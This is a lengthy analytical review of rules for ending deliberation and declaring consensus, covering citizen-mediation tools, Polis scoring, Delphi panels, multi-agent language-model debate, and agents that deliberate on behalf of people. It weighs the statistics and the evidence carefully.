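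Unlike an organiser who keeps polling until a panel happens to reach 70%, a mediator is supposed to look for words that people can accept, and the approval it finds may be sincere. But a statement can win approval by leaving out what people disagree about. All ten residents might approve of a statement that their main street should be safe and welcoming to everyone, and still disagree about whether to close it to cars, which is the question they met to discuss.

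Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine's search for acceptable wording, a simulated election, contributed more to high endorsement than any other part of the system. A group of 155 outside raters found its statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators' statements. But the experiments used groups of at most five, and the designers warn that seeking endorsement from much larger groups could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". For 1,000 people, they suggest dividing participants into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the results ten tables at a time. Every merge would require another search for acceptable wording, and a disputed point could be lost each time.

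### Whether the mediator should aim for agreement

Some democratic theorists object to the system's goal. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the design leaves a group no way to finish without an explicit agreement or to conclude that its members' positions are irreconcilable. On this reading, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, after whom the system is named, asks people to be open to agreement but does not require them to reach it, and any result must remain open to challenge. Participants also never give one another reasons, so a person who changes position is responding to a program's draft and not to another citizen's argument. (Habermolt, covered later, goes further by having AI agents deliberate in people's place.)

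In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra makes the related argument that the system optimises language for agreement and may create an illusion of consensus without resolving the underlying tensions. He also thinks the experiments should have measured whether participants came to trust and respect their opponents. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help deliberation but also questions the nature of AI-generated agreement.

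The designers reply that a group statement need not express a single view. People may endorse it as a fair account of where they differ, which Tessler and colleagues call "settled disagreement". In a later paper, they define common ground as whatever participants accept for the purposes of the discussion. They say a statement could report agreement on one point and disagreement on another, and that people remain free to reject what the system proposes. They concede that private mediation may do less than a meeting to build trust, but point out that it protects people from social pressure.

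This answers the objection that a group statement must hide disagreement, and it conflicts with Palomo Hernández's further claim that the system treats its output as closed to debate. It doesn't settle how the system should recognise a failure to agree. A statement that records a split has to win the same election as one that hides it, and participants cannot vote for issuing no statement. They can still give every draft a low endorsement rating, and if organisers published those ratings, readers could at least see that an attempt had failed.

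### Changing the options

Other systems change the proposal itself. *Cyber-human social co-operating system* (Kato, Owa and colleagues, 2025) describes software from Hitachi and Kyoto University that includes a "consensus-building facilitator". Participants rank a set of policies, mark the ones they could permit, and rate how much different policy features matter to them. The program then offers an option within what people can permit, a compromise, or a new option meant to overcome the conflict between the existing ones. It works toward a final consensus through dialogue with the participants.

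Kato and colleagues count a decision as consensus if nobody objects to it strongly enough to refuse assent. This is close to the rule of non-opposition. New options, such as a weekend closure that all the residents would accept, can also bring real progress.

A facilitator who keeps changing the options until everyone assents is likely to get consensus eventually, even if each proposal has a low chance of success. Any agreement rule without a cap on attempts has this problem. Suppose each new proposal has a one-in-five chance of winning unanimous assent, whether on its merits or because people want the meeting to end. The group then has an 89% chance of reaching consensus within ten proposals. A reader who sees only the accepted proposal cannot tell whether it was the first or the tenth.

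### Polis and its consensus score

Polis, an open-source web application first built in 2012, collects opinions without trying to bring them together. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* that participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements. The program draws a map on which people who vote alike appear close together, and divides participants into two to five opinion groups.

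The best number of groups can change as votes arrive, so Polis adopts a new number only after it has come out best four times in a row. This rule keeps the map stable, but the organiser decides when the conversation ends. According to The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, a conversation usually runs for days or weeks before organisers pass its results to a further discussion. Those results include both the statements people agreed on and those that divided them, so the process can finish properly without consensus.

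To find statements that every group supports, Polis calculates a group-informed consensus score:

C = Π (1 + A) / (2 + N)

For each group, A is the number of members who agreed with the statement and N is the number who voted on it, including those who passed. Π means the program multiplies all the groups' estimates together. Adding 1 to A and 2 to N makes each group's estimate start at one half before anyone votes.

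Suppose there are two groups, one of 800 people and one of 200, and everyone votes.

| Statement | Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Agreement overall | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Y | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

A 75% threshold would accept X and reject Y, even though most of the smaller group opposes or passes on X. The consensus score ranks Y well above X.

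The closing date can affect a statement's score. A statement scores 0.64 if three members of each group have voted on it and all agreed, but 0.94 if 30 members of each group have done so. A popular statement submitted on the last day may therefore rank below a less popular one from the first week. Polis reduces this problem by showing new statements to participants more often, but it still needs time to collect the votes.

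#### Choosing principles for a language model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used Polis in 2023 for its Collective Constitutional AI project. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic used the consensus score to decide which statements to keep, edited them into a list of principles and trained a language model to follow it. It left out statements with little support overall or with support from only one of the two opinion groups. Anthropic applied this cut-off after the voting had ended, and it determined what counted as the public's view, much as a Delphi organiser's definition of agreement does.

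A cut-off on this score is harder to interpret than a percentage. With two large groups and a cut-off of 0.5, a statement passes if 95% of one group and 55% of the other agree (0.52), but fails if 70% of each group agrees (0.49). The score also depends on the number of groups, so a statement that 80% of every group supports scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. Polis works out the number of groups from the votes, so a statement could fall below a fixed cut-off when the program splits one group into two, even if nobody has changed their vote.

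### Stopping when experts add no new reasons

A group can also use AI to gather the known evidence and judge the discussion by the reasons people give. In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) combined Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with panels of six senior experts. Gemini helped prepare the questionnaires and answered them separately from the experts. In a test on treating insomnia, it took the same side as most of the panel on 19 of 20 questions, but gave no reasons based on experience or practicality.

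The experts had to justify every rating. They answered only once because Speed and Metwally wanted to avoid forcing them to converge. A human facilitator then sorted each item into one of four categories. The table shows the results for 159 items on strength training.

| Category | Requirement | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Strong consensus | At least 75% on the same side, for shared reasons | 60 |
| Conditional consensus | Ratings differ, but the reasons point to the same conditions | 94 |
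| Operational consensus | 67–74% on the same side, and the rest have only minor reservations | 5 |
| Divergent | No coherent agreement on ratings or reasons | 0 |

The three kinds of consensus add up to all 159 items, although the article also mentions a few items that did not reach consensus. Strong consensus makes up 38% of the 159. In a second study, on endurance training, the panel reached some form of consensus on 132 of 143 items.

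Conditional consensus can reveal agreement that percentages don't show. If one coach recommends training to exhaustion and another advises against it, their explanations may show that the first was thinking of experienced athletes and the second of beginners. But the category gives the facilitator a lot of discretion, because the same person helped write the questions, interpreted the reasons and decided whether differing answers were compatible.

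Speed and Metwally judged whether six experts were enough by looking for saturation, the point at which another expert adds no new kind of reason or condition that would change the advice. In both studies, the fifth expert still added something new and the sixth did not. This test resembles a stability rule applied to arguments instead of ratings. It could keep a group going when everyone has given the same answer but nobody has yet considered an important objection.

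Saturation depends on who is in the group, because people with similar backgrounds will run out of new reasons sooner. Eight less experienced practitioners also answered the strength questionnaire, and 38% of their ratings were neutral. Speed and Metwally judged many of their reasons vague and analysed them separately from the senior panel. That may be sensible for training advice, but an organiser would have no similar grounds for setting aside some residents' views about their own street. Saturation also doesn't mean agreement, so the ten residents could give every reason they have for and against closing the street and still split five to five.

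## AI agents that debate until they agree

Researchers usually test multi-agent debate on exam questions, which have known answers, unlike the ten residents' decision about their street. They can therefore count how often a termination rule ends a debate on a wrong answer. They can also apply several rules to the same debates, or rerun the same questions under a new rule, which is rarely possible with juries or expert panels.

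In a typical debate, the models first answer alone and then revise over several rounds, usually with access to one another's reasoning and answers. If they still disagree after the last allowed round, the program normally takes the majority answer. Some researchers use models from different companies, while others use copies of one model, whose answers differ because language models generate text partly at random.

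### Stopping at agreement

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues had three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) debate ten-option multiple-choice questions in eight subjects. The models gave a probability for every option in each of four rounds. Stopping as soon as all three favoured the same answer would have ended debates after 1.36 to 1.81 rounds on average, depending on the subject. Among debates that stopped before the last round, accuracy ranged from 67.9% in law to 94.9% in mathematics.

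The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions, and by the fourth round they had reached a wrong consensus on 469 of these (23.9%). They ended in wrong consensus on only 117 (5.3%) of the 2,195 questions on which they had agreed from the start. Immediate agreement was therefore much better evidence of a right answer than agreement after a dispute, but a rule that checks only for unanimity treats them alike.

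Disputed questions are probably harder, and the models would have got many of them wrong anyway, so these figures don't show that debate made the models less accurate. In fact, a majority vote after the debate was more accurate than one taken without any debate. But a user who sees only the unanimous final answer doesn't learn that the models first disagreed, which was a warning that the answer might be wrong.

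### How the models come to agree

*Who Convinced Whom* (2026) reports that when groups of three AI agents started with a 2–1 split and finished unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer 73–83% of the time. Initial majorities were also the most common source of wrong consensus. Juries show a similar pattern. In both cases, the majority may win through conformity or because most members reach its answer when they think again.

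In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models judged whether pieces of code were correct, first alone and then over three rounds of debate. Among the 291 pieces that received usable verdicts in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate, while accuracy changed by less than one point. Shu then repeated the second round, giving the models less information, to measure how much of the rise in unanimity remained.

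| What each model saw before judging again | Share of the rise in unanimity |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the other models | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 69% |
| The others' real verdicts, without reasons | 91.5% |
| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 100% |

When Shu simply asked the models to look again, without any contact between them, they tended to move towards the same verdict, and this accounted for most of the convergence. The Delphi trial by Chalmers and colleagues lacked this comparison. In Shu's study, 96.3% of changed verdicts went the way of the displayed majority, but many of those models would probably have moved that way alone. There was some conformity too, because when the displayed verdicts were random, 89.5% of changes still followed the majority.

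Sharing reasons along with verdicts raised unanimity by only about four percentage points more than sharing verdicts alone. Before the debate, at least one model had dissented from about two thirds of the panel's wrong decisions, but by the last round every wrong decision was unanimous. Shu therefore recommends running any independent check before the models reconsider or see one another's answers.

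Dropping questions during a debate can inflate measured agreement, just as losing participants can in Delphi panels. Shu dropped a piece of code once any model's reply contained no readable verdict, which left 323 of the original 600 pieces after one round of debate. The models had initially split 4–3 on 31% of the dropped pieces, compared with 4% of those that remained. Comparing all 600 pieces before the debate with those remaining afterwards would show unanimity rising from 25% to 94%, which overstates the real increase by about 13 points.

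The wording of the instructions also affects how often agents agree on a wrong answer. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varied how the instructions described the relations between three agents. When the descriptions were more positive, one team reached a wrong consensus on 32.0% of the questions on which its agents had initially disagreed, up from 11.2%. So a designer can't assume that a rate of wrong consensus measured with one set of models, questions and instructions will hold for another.

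Debate does not always produce agreement. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) reports that, in one set of 500 questions, a round of standard debate raised the share with no majority answer from 0.4% to 15.2%. Almost every question had a majority answer before the debate, so that share had little room to fall.

### Sending unclear cases to a person

Wang and colleagues propose that a program act on an answer only if the models' probabilities leave no other plausible candidate, and otherwise pass the question to a person. To decide what is plausible, they use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores into a set of candidate answers.

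The program first averages the three models' probabilities for each option. It does this for a batch of questions whose answers are known, and records a score for each one:

s = 1 − average probability of the right answer

A high score means that the models assigned the right answer a low probability. Suppose there are 99 of these questions and the designer will accept a 5% chance of excluding the right answer. The program uses the 95th smallest score as its cut-off, q. On a new question, it keeps every option whose average probability is at least 1 − q, and these options form the conformal set. If q is 0.90, it keeps options with 10% or more. Three models might all favour option B, with averages of 80% for B and 15% for C. Stopping at agreement would return B, but the conformal set contains both, so a person decides between them.

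If the new question comes from the same population as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the right answer stays in the set. This guarantee holds even if the models' probabilities aren't sensible.

That guarantee holds for a round that the designer has fixed in advance. If the designer instead stops at the first round with a single candidate, the choice of round depends on the results, which is optional stopping again. Each round's set may omit the right answer on 5% of questions, and those questions can differ between rounds, so over four rounds the right answer could be missing at some point on as many as 20%. The guarantee is also an average over sets of all sizes, so it doesn't mean that 95% of single answers are right.

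At the fourth round, the conformal sets contained more than one candidate for 81.9% of the 586 wrong unanimous answers and 31.9% of the 3,434 correct ones. A person reviewing all of these cases would have had to check about 1,575 answers to find 480 errors. About 4% of the remaining unanimous answers would have been wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers.

How useful this is depends on the subject. In law, an option needed an average probability of only 0.3% to stay in the set, so the sets contained nearly seven of the ten options on average. They flagged 97.5% of wrong consensuses but also 95.9% of correct ones, so almost every case would go to a lawyer. In mathematics, the sets flagged few correct answers but caught only 11.4% of the wrong ones.

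A much simpler rule, acting only when the leading option's average probability reached 95%, did about as well. It would have flagged 79.4% of wrong consensuses and 26.8% of correct ones. Most of the safety therefore comes from checking the models' confidence as well as their agreement. The conformal method's advantages are the guarantee and the short list of candidates it gives the reviewer. But setting its cut-off requires questions with known answers, so it can't be applied to a question like the residents'.

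### A test designed for repeated checks

The sequential probability ratio test, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald, allows a check after every observation. Morandi's rule, described at the start, is based on this test and turns each round's agreement score into the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. With a 5% tolerance for each kind of error, the debate stops when the running total of these logarithms reaches +2.94 or −2.94.

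The upper boundary is 2.94, the natural logarithm of 19 (0.95/0.05), so the total reaches it only when the scores so far are at least 19 times as likely in a converged debate as in an unconverged one. If converged debates reach that boundary 95% of the time, unconverged ones can reach it at most 5% of the time (0.95/19). This limit holds however often the program checks, because the calculation covers the whole sequence of scores up to the stopping point.

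In Morandi's worked example, the addition for an agreement score s simplifies to about:

2.5 log s − 3 log (1 − s) − 0.58

A single score of 0.85 is enough to end the debate at once, but lower scores can also end it by adding up over several rounds. Scores of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 in successive rounds add 0.90, 1.50 and 2.14, so the total passes the threshold of 2.94 after the third round.

The example uses likelihoods that Morandi chose for a simulation. For a test on real debates, Morandi ran GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 arithmetic word problems and 200 multiple-choice questions, after estimating the likelihoods from 40 questions of each type. The estimates were based on a comparison of debates that ended with right answers and those that ended with wrong ones, so the program was now testing whether the agreement was likely to be correct.

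| Rule | Arithmetic: accuracy and model calls per question | Multiple choice: accuracy and model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| One vote, no debate | 99.0%, 3 calls | 94.4%, 3 calls |
| Five rounds | 99.0%, 15 calls | 93.8%, 15 calls |
| Sequential test, cap of eight rounds | 97.0%, 4 calls | 94.2%, 32 calls |

On arithmetic, the sequential test almost always stopped after one round. This saved nearly three quarters of the calls that five rounds required but lowered accuracy by two percentage points. On multiple-choice questions, the test ran to the cap 99.5% of the time. Agreement scores on these questions averaged 0.93 in debates that ended with right answers and 0.95 in debates that ended with wrong ones. Because the scores differed so little, each likelihood ratio was close to 1, its logarithm was close to 0, and the sum of the logarithms hardly changed.

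Morandi regards this as a useful warning that the score contains no information about correctness, which a designer would want to know. But the problem was already apparent from the preliminary 40 questions, before the program made 32 calls for each of the others. The arithmetic result is also weakly supported, because if the models get 99% of such problems right, a sample of 40 will contain very few debates that end in a wrong answer, perhaps none, from which to estimate what such debates look like.

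None of the differences in accuracy within either set is statistically significant, including the two-point loss. The cheapest option, a single vote, did as well as any other. A stopping rule saves money only by shortening a debate, and there was little reason to debate these questions.

### Waiting for opinions to settle

Stability rules end a debate when another round would change little. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) applied such a rule to debates among seven copies of a model, on tasks such as spotting false statements and choosing the better of two answers.

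After each round, their program counts how many of the seven copies are right on each question in a large batch and fits a smooth curve to these counts. It compares this curve with the previous round's using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of the first curve and 37% of the second lie below a given level of accuracy, the gap at that level is 0.03. The program stops when the largest gap has stayed under 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

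This rule stopped debates after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was at most about one percentage point lower than after the full ten, so it works as a way to save computing time. However, on one set of questions, most groups had either all seven copies right or all seven wrong by round 2. Both kinds of group are perfectly stable, so the rule doesn't distinguish between them.

The rule also measures the batch as a whole. If as many debates move from right to wrong as from wrong to right, the curve stays the same and the program detects no change, much as McNemar's test does not detect switches that balance out. Because the rule counts correct answers, it works only on questions with known answers. A designer could use it to find a suitable number of rounds for a type of task, but not to decide when a particular new debate should end.

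Letting agents continue debating after they reach a stable agreement doesn't remove their errors. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), agents judged whether documents were relevant to a search. The study continued 651 cases that had reached agreement in round 1 through to round 5. About 96% were still in agreement at the end, and the rate of spurious consensus was about 5% in both rounds. Results were worse for cases that were still unclear after two rounds, because further debate pushed the agents towards wrongly judging documents irrelevant.

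In Morandi's simulation, a rule that stopped when two successive agreement scores differed by no more than 0.05 identified converged debates no better than chance. This is weak evidence against stability, because the simulation drew each round's score independently of the last, so two similar scores in a row could only be a coincidence. In real debates, each round depends on earlier ones, and stability shows that further rounds are unlikely to change the answer, but not that the answer is right.

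### Voting or consensus

A program can have the models discuss a question and then vote, instead of waiting for them to agree. Kaesberg and colleagues compared three agreement rules with four kinds of vote, using groups of three agents built on the small model Llama 3 8B. The table shows average scores out of 100 and omits one voting method that often failed to produce a decision.

| Task | One model, reasoning step by step | Voting | Consensus |
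|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Specialist knowledge (GPQA) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Multi-step reasoning (StrategyQA) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus works better for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. They suggest that repeated checking catches factual errors, while voting preserves several lines of reasoning. But voting's advantage comes almost entirely from two of the three reasoning tasks, and the methods tie on the third. Kaesberg's 2024 thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, found a similar division, but it belongs to the same line of experiments and isn't independent support.

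The consensus and voting rules also differed in how long the agents debated. Under consensus rules, debates ended after 1.42 rounds on average, because agents could agree at once. Under voting rules, they lasted 3.38 rounds, because agents could not vote until they had discussed the problem for three turns. On the murder mysteries, groups that sought consensus did no better than one model working alone, as one would expect if the agents usually accepted the first solution offered. When the researchers made every agent draft its own answer before reading anyone else's, performance improved by up to 3.3%. The extra discussion is a less likely reason for voting's success, since accuracy on the multi-step reasoning task tended to fall slightly as the number of rounds before the vote increased.

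The height of the threshold mattered much less. Moving between a majority, a supermajority of more than 66% and unanimity changed scores by at most 3.5 points, in no consistent direction. With three agents, two votes satisfy both of the lower thresholds, which weakens this comparison.

The table leaves out one voting method, approval voting, in which agents may vote for as many answers as they like. It ended without a decision in 59% of cases because the agents often approved every answer, which produced a tie. Asking "can you live with this?" may therefore reveal little when the participants are language models that tend to be agreeable.

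#### Larger models and more agents

Model size complicates the choice. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave agents a Japanese statute and asked whether a statement followed from it. In the consensus version, the agents sought unanimity but accepted a supermajority if they reached the limit on discussion. In the other version, they discussed the question for a set number of rounds and then ranked the answers.

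| Model | Consensus | Voting | One model, best of three samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.5% | 84.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.6% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2% | 89.4% | 83.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 64.5% | 68.5% | 73.1% |

The last column takes the most common of three independent answers. Consensus did better with the two larger models and voting with the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues explain that strong models can find faults in one another's arguments, while weak ones give in too easily. This fits the earlier results, since applying a statute is closer to the reasoning tasks, where voting also helped an 8-billion-parameter model. But the test had only 264 questions, so the gap between voting and consensus for each model is about 6 to 11 questions. Four models are also too few to identify a size at which the better method changes.

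The number of agents and answer options also matters. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, applied several rules to the same debates among three, five or seven agents. Stopping at the first majority did best on yes-or-no reasoning questions. Requiring unanimity did best with five agents and four options. With seven agents and ten options, where unanimity is hard to reach, the best results mostly came from a rule based on entropy, a measure of how scattered the answers are:

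H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents who choose answer i. H is 0 when all agents agree and highest when they are spread evenly over the options. The debate stops when H falls below a limit that rises with the number of agents. On a four-option question, the limit is about 0.69 for three agents, so a 2–1 split (0.92) continues the debate and only a unanimous answer ends it. For seven agents, the limit is about 1.25, so a 4–3 split (0.99) ends the debate but a 4–2–1 split (1.38) does not, although the leading answer has four supporters in both. A scattered opposition can therefore prolong the debate under this rule, whereas it makes no difference under a simple threshold.

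Bilgin and colleagues applied their rules to finished debates, so their findings reflect only which moment of a debate each rule selects as the result. Kaesberg and colleagues ran new debates for each rule and asked agents either to converge or to vote, so the rule could also change what the agents wrote. This difference may be one more reason why the studies favour different rules. Many of the differences Bilgin and colleagues found were also too small to be statistically significant with 100 questions per task.

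### What debate adds to a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked whether the models need to debate at all. On seven sets of questions, they compared a majority vote among five copies of a model without debate to votes held after two, three or five rounds of debate.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five models vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
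| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting alone produced the best average for both models, and accuracy fell as the debate went on. For Qwen, the whole gap between voting and two rounds of debate comes from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six sets, voting and debate tied at about 73%.

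Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of how agents update. Suppose an agent has six tokens for the right answer and four for a wrong one, and answers by drawing a token at random, so it is right 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from agents like itself and adds a matching token for each. On average, three of these answers are right and two are wrong, which gives it nine right tokens out of 15, still 60%. A particular agent may become more or less accurate by chance, but its expected accuracy stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

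Debating to agreement can lower a group's accuracy even if each member's accuracy stays the same, because a majority vote works best when members make different mistakes. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If they debate until they all give the same answer, and each is still right 60% of the time, the group is right only 60% of the time, because the agents are now all right or all wrong together.

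The argument depends on right and wrong answers being equally persuasive. If right answers come with better reasons, and the agents can recognise them, debate should help. Hu and colleagues prove that debate beats a vote under assumptions of this kind, including that at least one agent starts with a correct understanding of the question and that the question fits that understanding best. The two proofs are compatible because they make different assumptions about whether models can tell a good argument from a bad one. Whether they can seems to vary with the model and the task. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 81.8% with debate and 77.8% with a vote on one set of questions, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.0% with debate and 81.8% with a vote on another.

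Choi and colleagues estimated how much better debate could be if agents never abandoned a right answer. On logic questions, preventing those losses raised Qwen's accuracy after five rounds from 50% to 68%. A real program can't do this because it doesn't know which answers are right. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) also suggests that teams lose right answers. With Ministral 3 8B on hard arithmetic, at least one member of the team found the right answer to 53.0% of problems, but the team's final answer was right for only 20.7%. Debate doesn't explain the whole gap, since a vote would also have overruled some lone members who were right.

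One compromise is to vote first and debate only if the votes differ. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) tested this with two small models in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, taking three votes on each question and debating only when all three differed. Accuracy rose by 1.3 and 1.7 percentage points over the best single method. The gain was small because in 66% of the cases where debate would have helped, the three votes were unanimous and wrong, so a program that continues only after disagreement would stop before debating them.

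## AI agents that deliberate in place of people

In most multi-agent debates the agents represent nobody, but researchers also build agents to stand in for particular people. They put a person's opinions into each agent's instructions and let the agents deliberate in people's place. The aim is to save time and deliberate at a larger scale, since assemblies take months to run and expert panels take up experts' time. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a Delphi process in which language models replace both the panel and its mediator, and people only specify the question. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, suggest that agents could represent people in far more discussions than those people have time for, including technical discussions they would need training to join.

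If ten agents representing ten residents agree to close the main street, the residents have not agreed to anything. The agents' agreement is useful only if it is good evidence of what the residents would have agreed on.

### Judging a stand-in by the outcome

An agent doesn't have to write exactly what its person would have written. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose that it represents someone well if putting it in their place leads to an equivalent outcome. In simplified form, the measure is:

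gap = the largest value of |V(people, τ) − V(agents, τ)| over all procedures τ

Here τ is a procedure for reaching a decision, and V is how much the members can expect to like the result. A smaller gap means better representation.

The termination rule is part of the procedure, so an agent can pass this test under one rule and fail it under another. Suppose nine residents want to close the street and one firmly opposes it, but her agent gives in after one round. Under majority rule, the street closes whether the residents or their agents deliberate. Under unanimity, the agents report consensus where the residents would have reported disagreement.

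Jarrett and colleagues tested AI stand-ins on records from the Habermas Machine experiments, in which people criticised a draft group statement. They trained models to write these critiques, replaced one member's critique or everyone's with model-written ones, and had the mediator revise the statement again. Critiques from untrained models lowered members' predicted agreement with the final statement, while critiques from trained models lowered it little or not at all.

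This evidence is limited because the agents wrote only the critiques, and people still wrote the opinions. The study also used another model to estimate how much participants would agree, rather than asking them. The mediator tended to ignore unusual critiques, so replacing one critique made little difference, whoever wrote the replacement. In one example, a participant worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad, but the smaller trained agent only praised the draft. Such an agent can pass an outcome test if the mediator would have ignored the person's objection anyway. Jarrett and colleagues intend their agents for simulating decision procedures, not for replacing people in real decisions.

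### Replaying 100 human groups

Agents that imitate individuals well can still imitate a group badly. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents built from interviews reproduced people's answers almost as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. But in the paper's own tests, models' beliefs changed in systematically different ways from people's.

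*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compares agents with 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason card task by text chat. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "every card with a vowel has an even number on the back". The right answer is to turn over the vowels and the odd numbers, because only those cards can break the rule. Before the discussion, 11% of participants answered correctly.

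Shao created an agent for each participant, gave it that person's first answer, told it to defend that answer, and reminded it to do so at every turn. All the agents used the same DeepSeek model, in either chat or reasoning mode. They could write a message or pass. A discussion ended when the agents had settled on one answer for two rounds, when they all passed, or when they reached 25 messages. Each agent then gave a final answer.

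The human groups' rate of full consensus depends on how one counts the participants who never posted a message. About a fifth of participants posted nothing, and the records kept their last known answers.

| What counts | Human groups | Full consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Every member's last recorded answer | 100 | 24.0% |
| Only answers that members submitted | 98 | 52.0% |
| Only members who posted a message | 100 | 57.0% |
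| Only groups in which every member posted | 45 | 51.1% |

The agents almost never stayed silent, so the 45 groups in which everyone spoke are a fairer comparison. People in these groups reached full consensus 51.1% of the time, compared with 85.2% for chat agents and 95.6% for reasoning agents. Counting only submitted answers gives almost the same gaps, 34 and 44 percentage points.

To test whether the stopping rule caused this, Shao turned off early stopping, which had ended discussions once the agents agreed, and ran every discussion to the message limit. Across all 100 groups, full consensus hardly changed, rising from 86% to 87% in chat mode and from 96% to 100% in reasoning mode. The stopping rule was not the cause, so an organiser could not have fixed the problem by making the agents talk for longer.

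Chat agents and reasoning agents seem to have reached agreement in different ways. When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another, full consensus among chat agents fell from 87% to 31%, so most of their agreement depended on reading each other's messages. Reasoning agents still agreed in 91% of groups, always on the right answer, probably because they had solved or recognised the puzzle and abandoned the answers they were supposed to represent. In the main experiment, only 17% of reasoning agents kept their person's first answer throughout.

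Shao also replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with the words "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle", and kept the logic the same. The reasoning agents reached full consensus in 98.7% of groups, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer, up from 12.0% with the original cards. Someone using these agents to predict how often people agree on a mistake would therefore get very different estimates from two versions of the same puzzle.

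Shao's study is limited mainly by its single task and small number of models. In a check with another model, Qwen3-14B, 65.7% of all groups reached full consensus. That is far above the human figure of 24%, but only about 9 to 14 points above the human figures of 57% and 52% under other definitions. The gap between AI and human groups may therefore be much smaller with some models. Shao also chose the 45-group comparison after seeing the results, although the planned comparison of all 100 groups showed an even larger gap.

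The result may not apply to questions of value either, because these have no right answer for agents to find and agree on. When Shao used agents to replay five student groups' discussions of AI in hiring, the agents converged less than the students had. The study included only 20 students, so this is weak evidence.

### Questions without a right answer

For *DEBATE* (2025), Chuang, Tu and colleagues recorded 697 groups of four people in the United States discussing contested claims, such as that euthanasia can be justified. Each person privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6 before and after the discussion. The researchers then simulated the discussions of groups held back for testing, using agents given the participants' profiles and opening views.

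Within a group, the standard deviation of private ratings fell by 0.34 among agents using Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.10 among people. After Chuang and colleagues trained the model on messages from other groups, the standard deviation fell by only 0.06. Training can therefore remove the excess agreement, but this training required transcripts of real discussions. The transcripts need not cover the same topic, since the training also helped on topics the model had not seen.

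Agents may also converge without influencing one another. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had groups of six agents with Korean profiles discuss policy questions for three rounds. With the main model, 35% to 50% of agents changed sides, and most evenly split groups ended with a clear majority. The researchers then repeated the test with each agent seeing only its own earlier messages. With five of the six models they tried, groups reached nearly the same result as when agents could see one another's messages.

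On six of seven questions, groups ended close together whether they began united on one side, united on the other or evenly divided. On five questions, the Korean public's position lay outside the range where the groups ended. This is what one would expect if agents are drawn to a model's own view, like the hidden anchor that Pokharel and Dantu describe.

Adding one line that restated an agent's starting position greatly reduced these changes in all six models. A designer can therefore make a group look stubborn or persuadable by including or omitting that line. A stability rule would end the stubborn group's discussion sooner, but it couldn't show which version was more like the people the agents stood in for. Giving the agents more detailed information about those people may not solve this. Jang and colleagues also built agents from the records of 498 respondents to a survey for a Korean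 deliberative poll on nuclear reactors. These agents reproduced neither the panel's opening opinions nor how its opinions changed.

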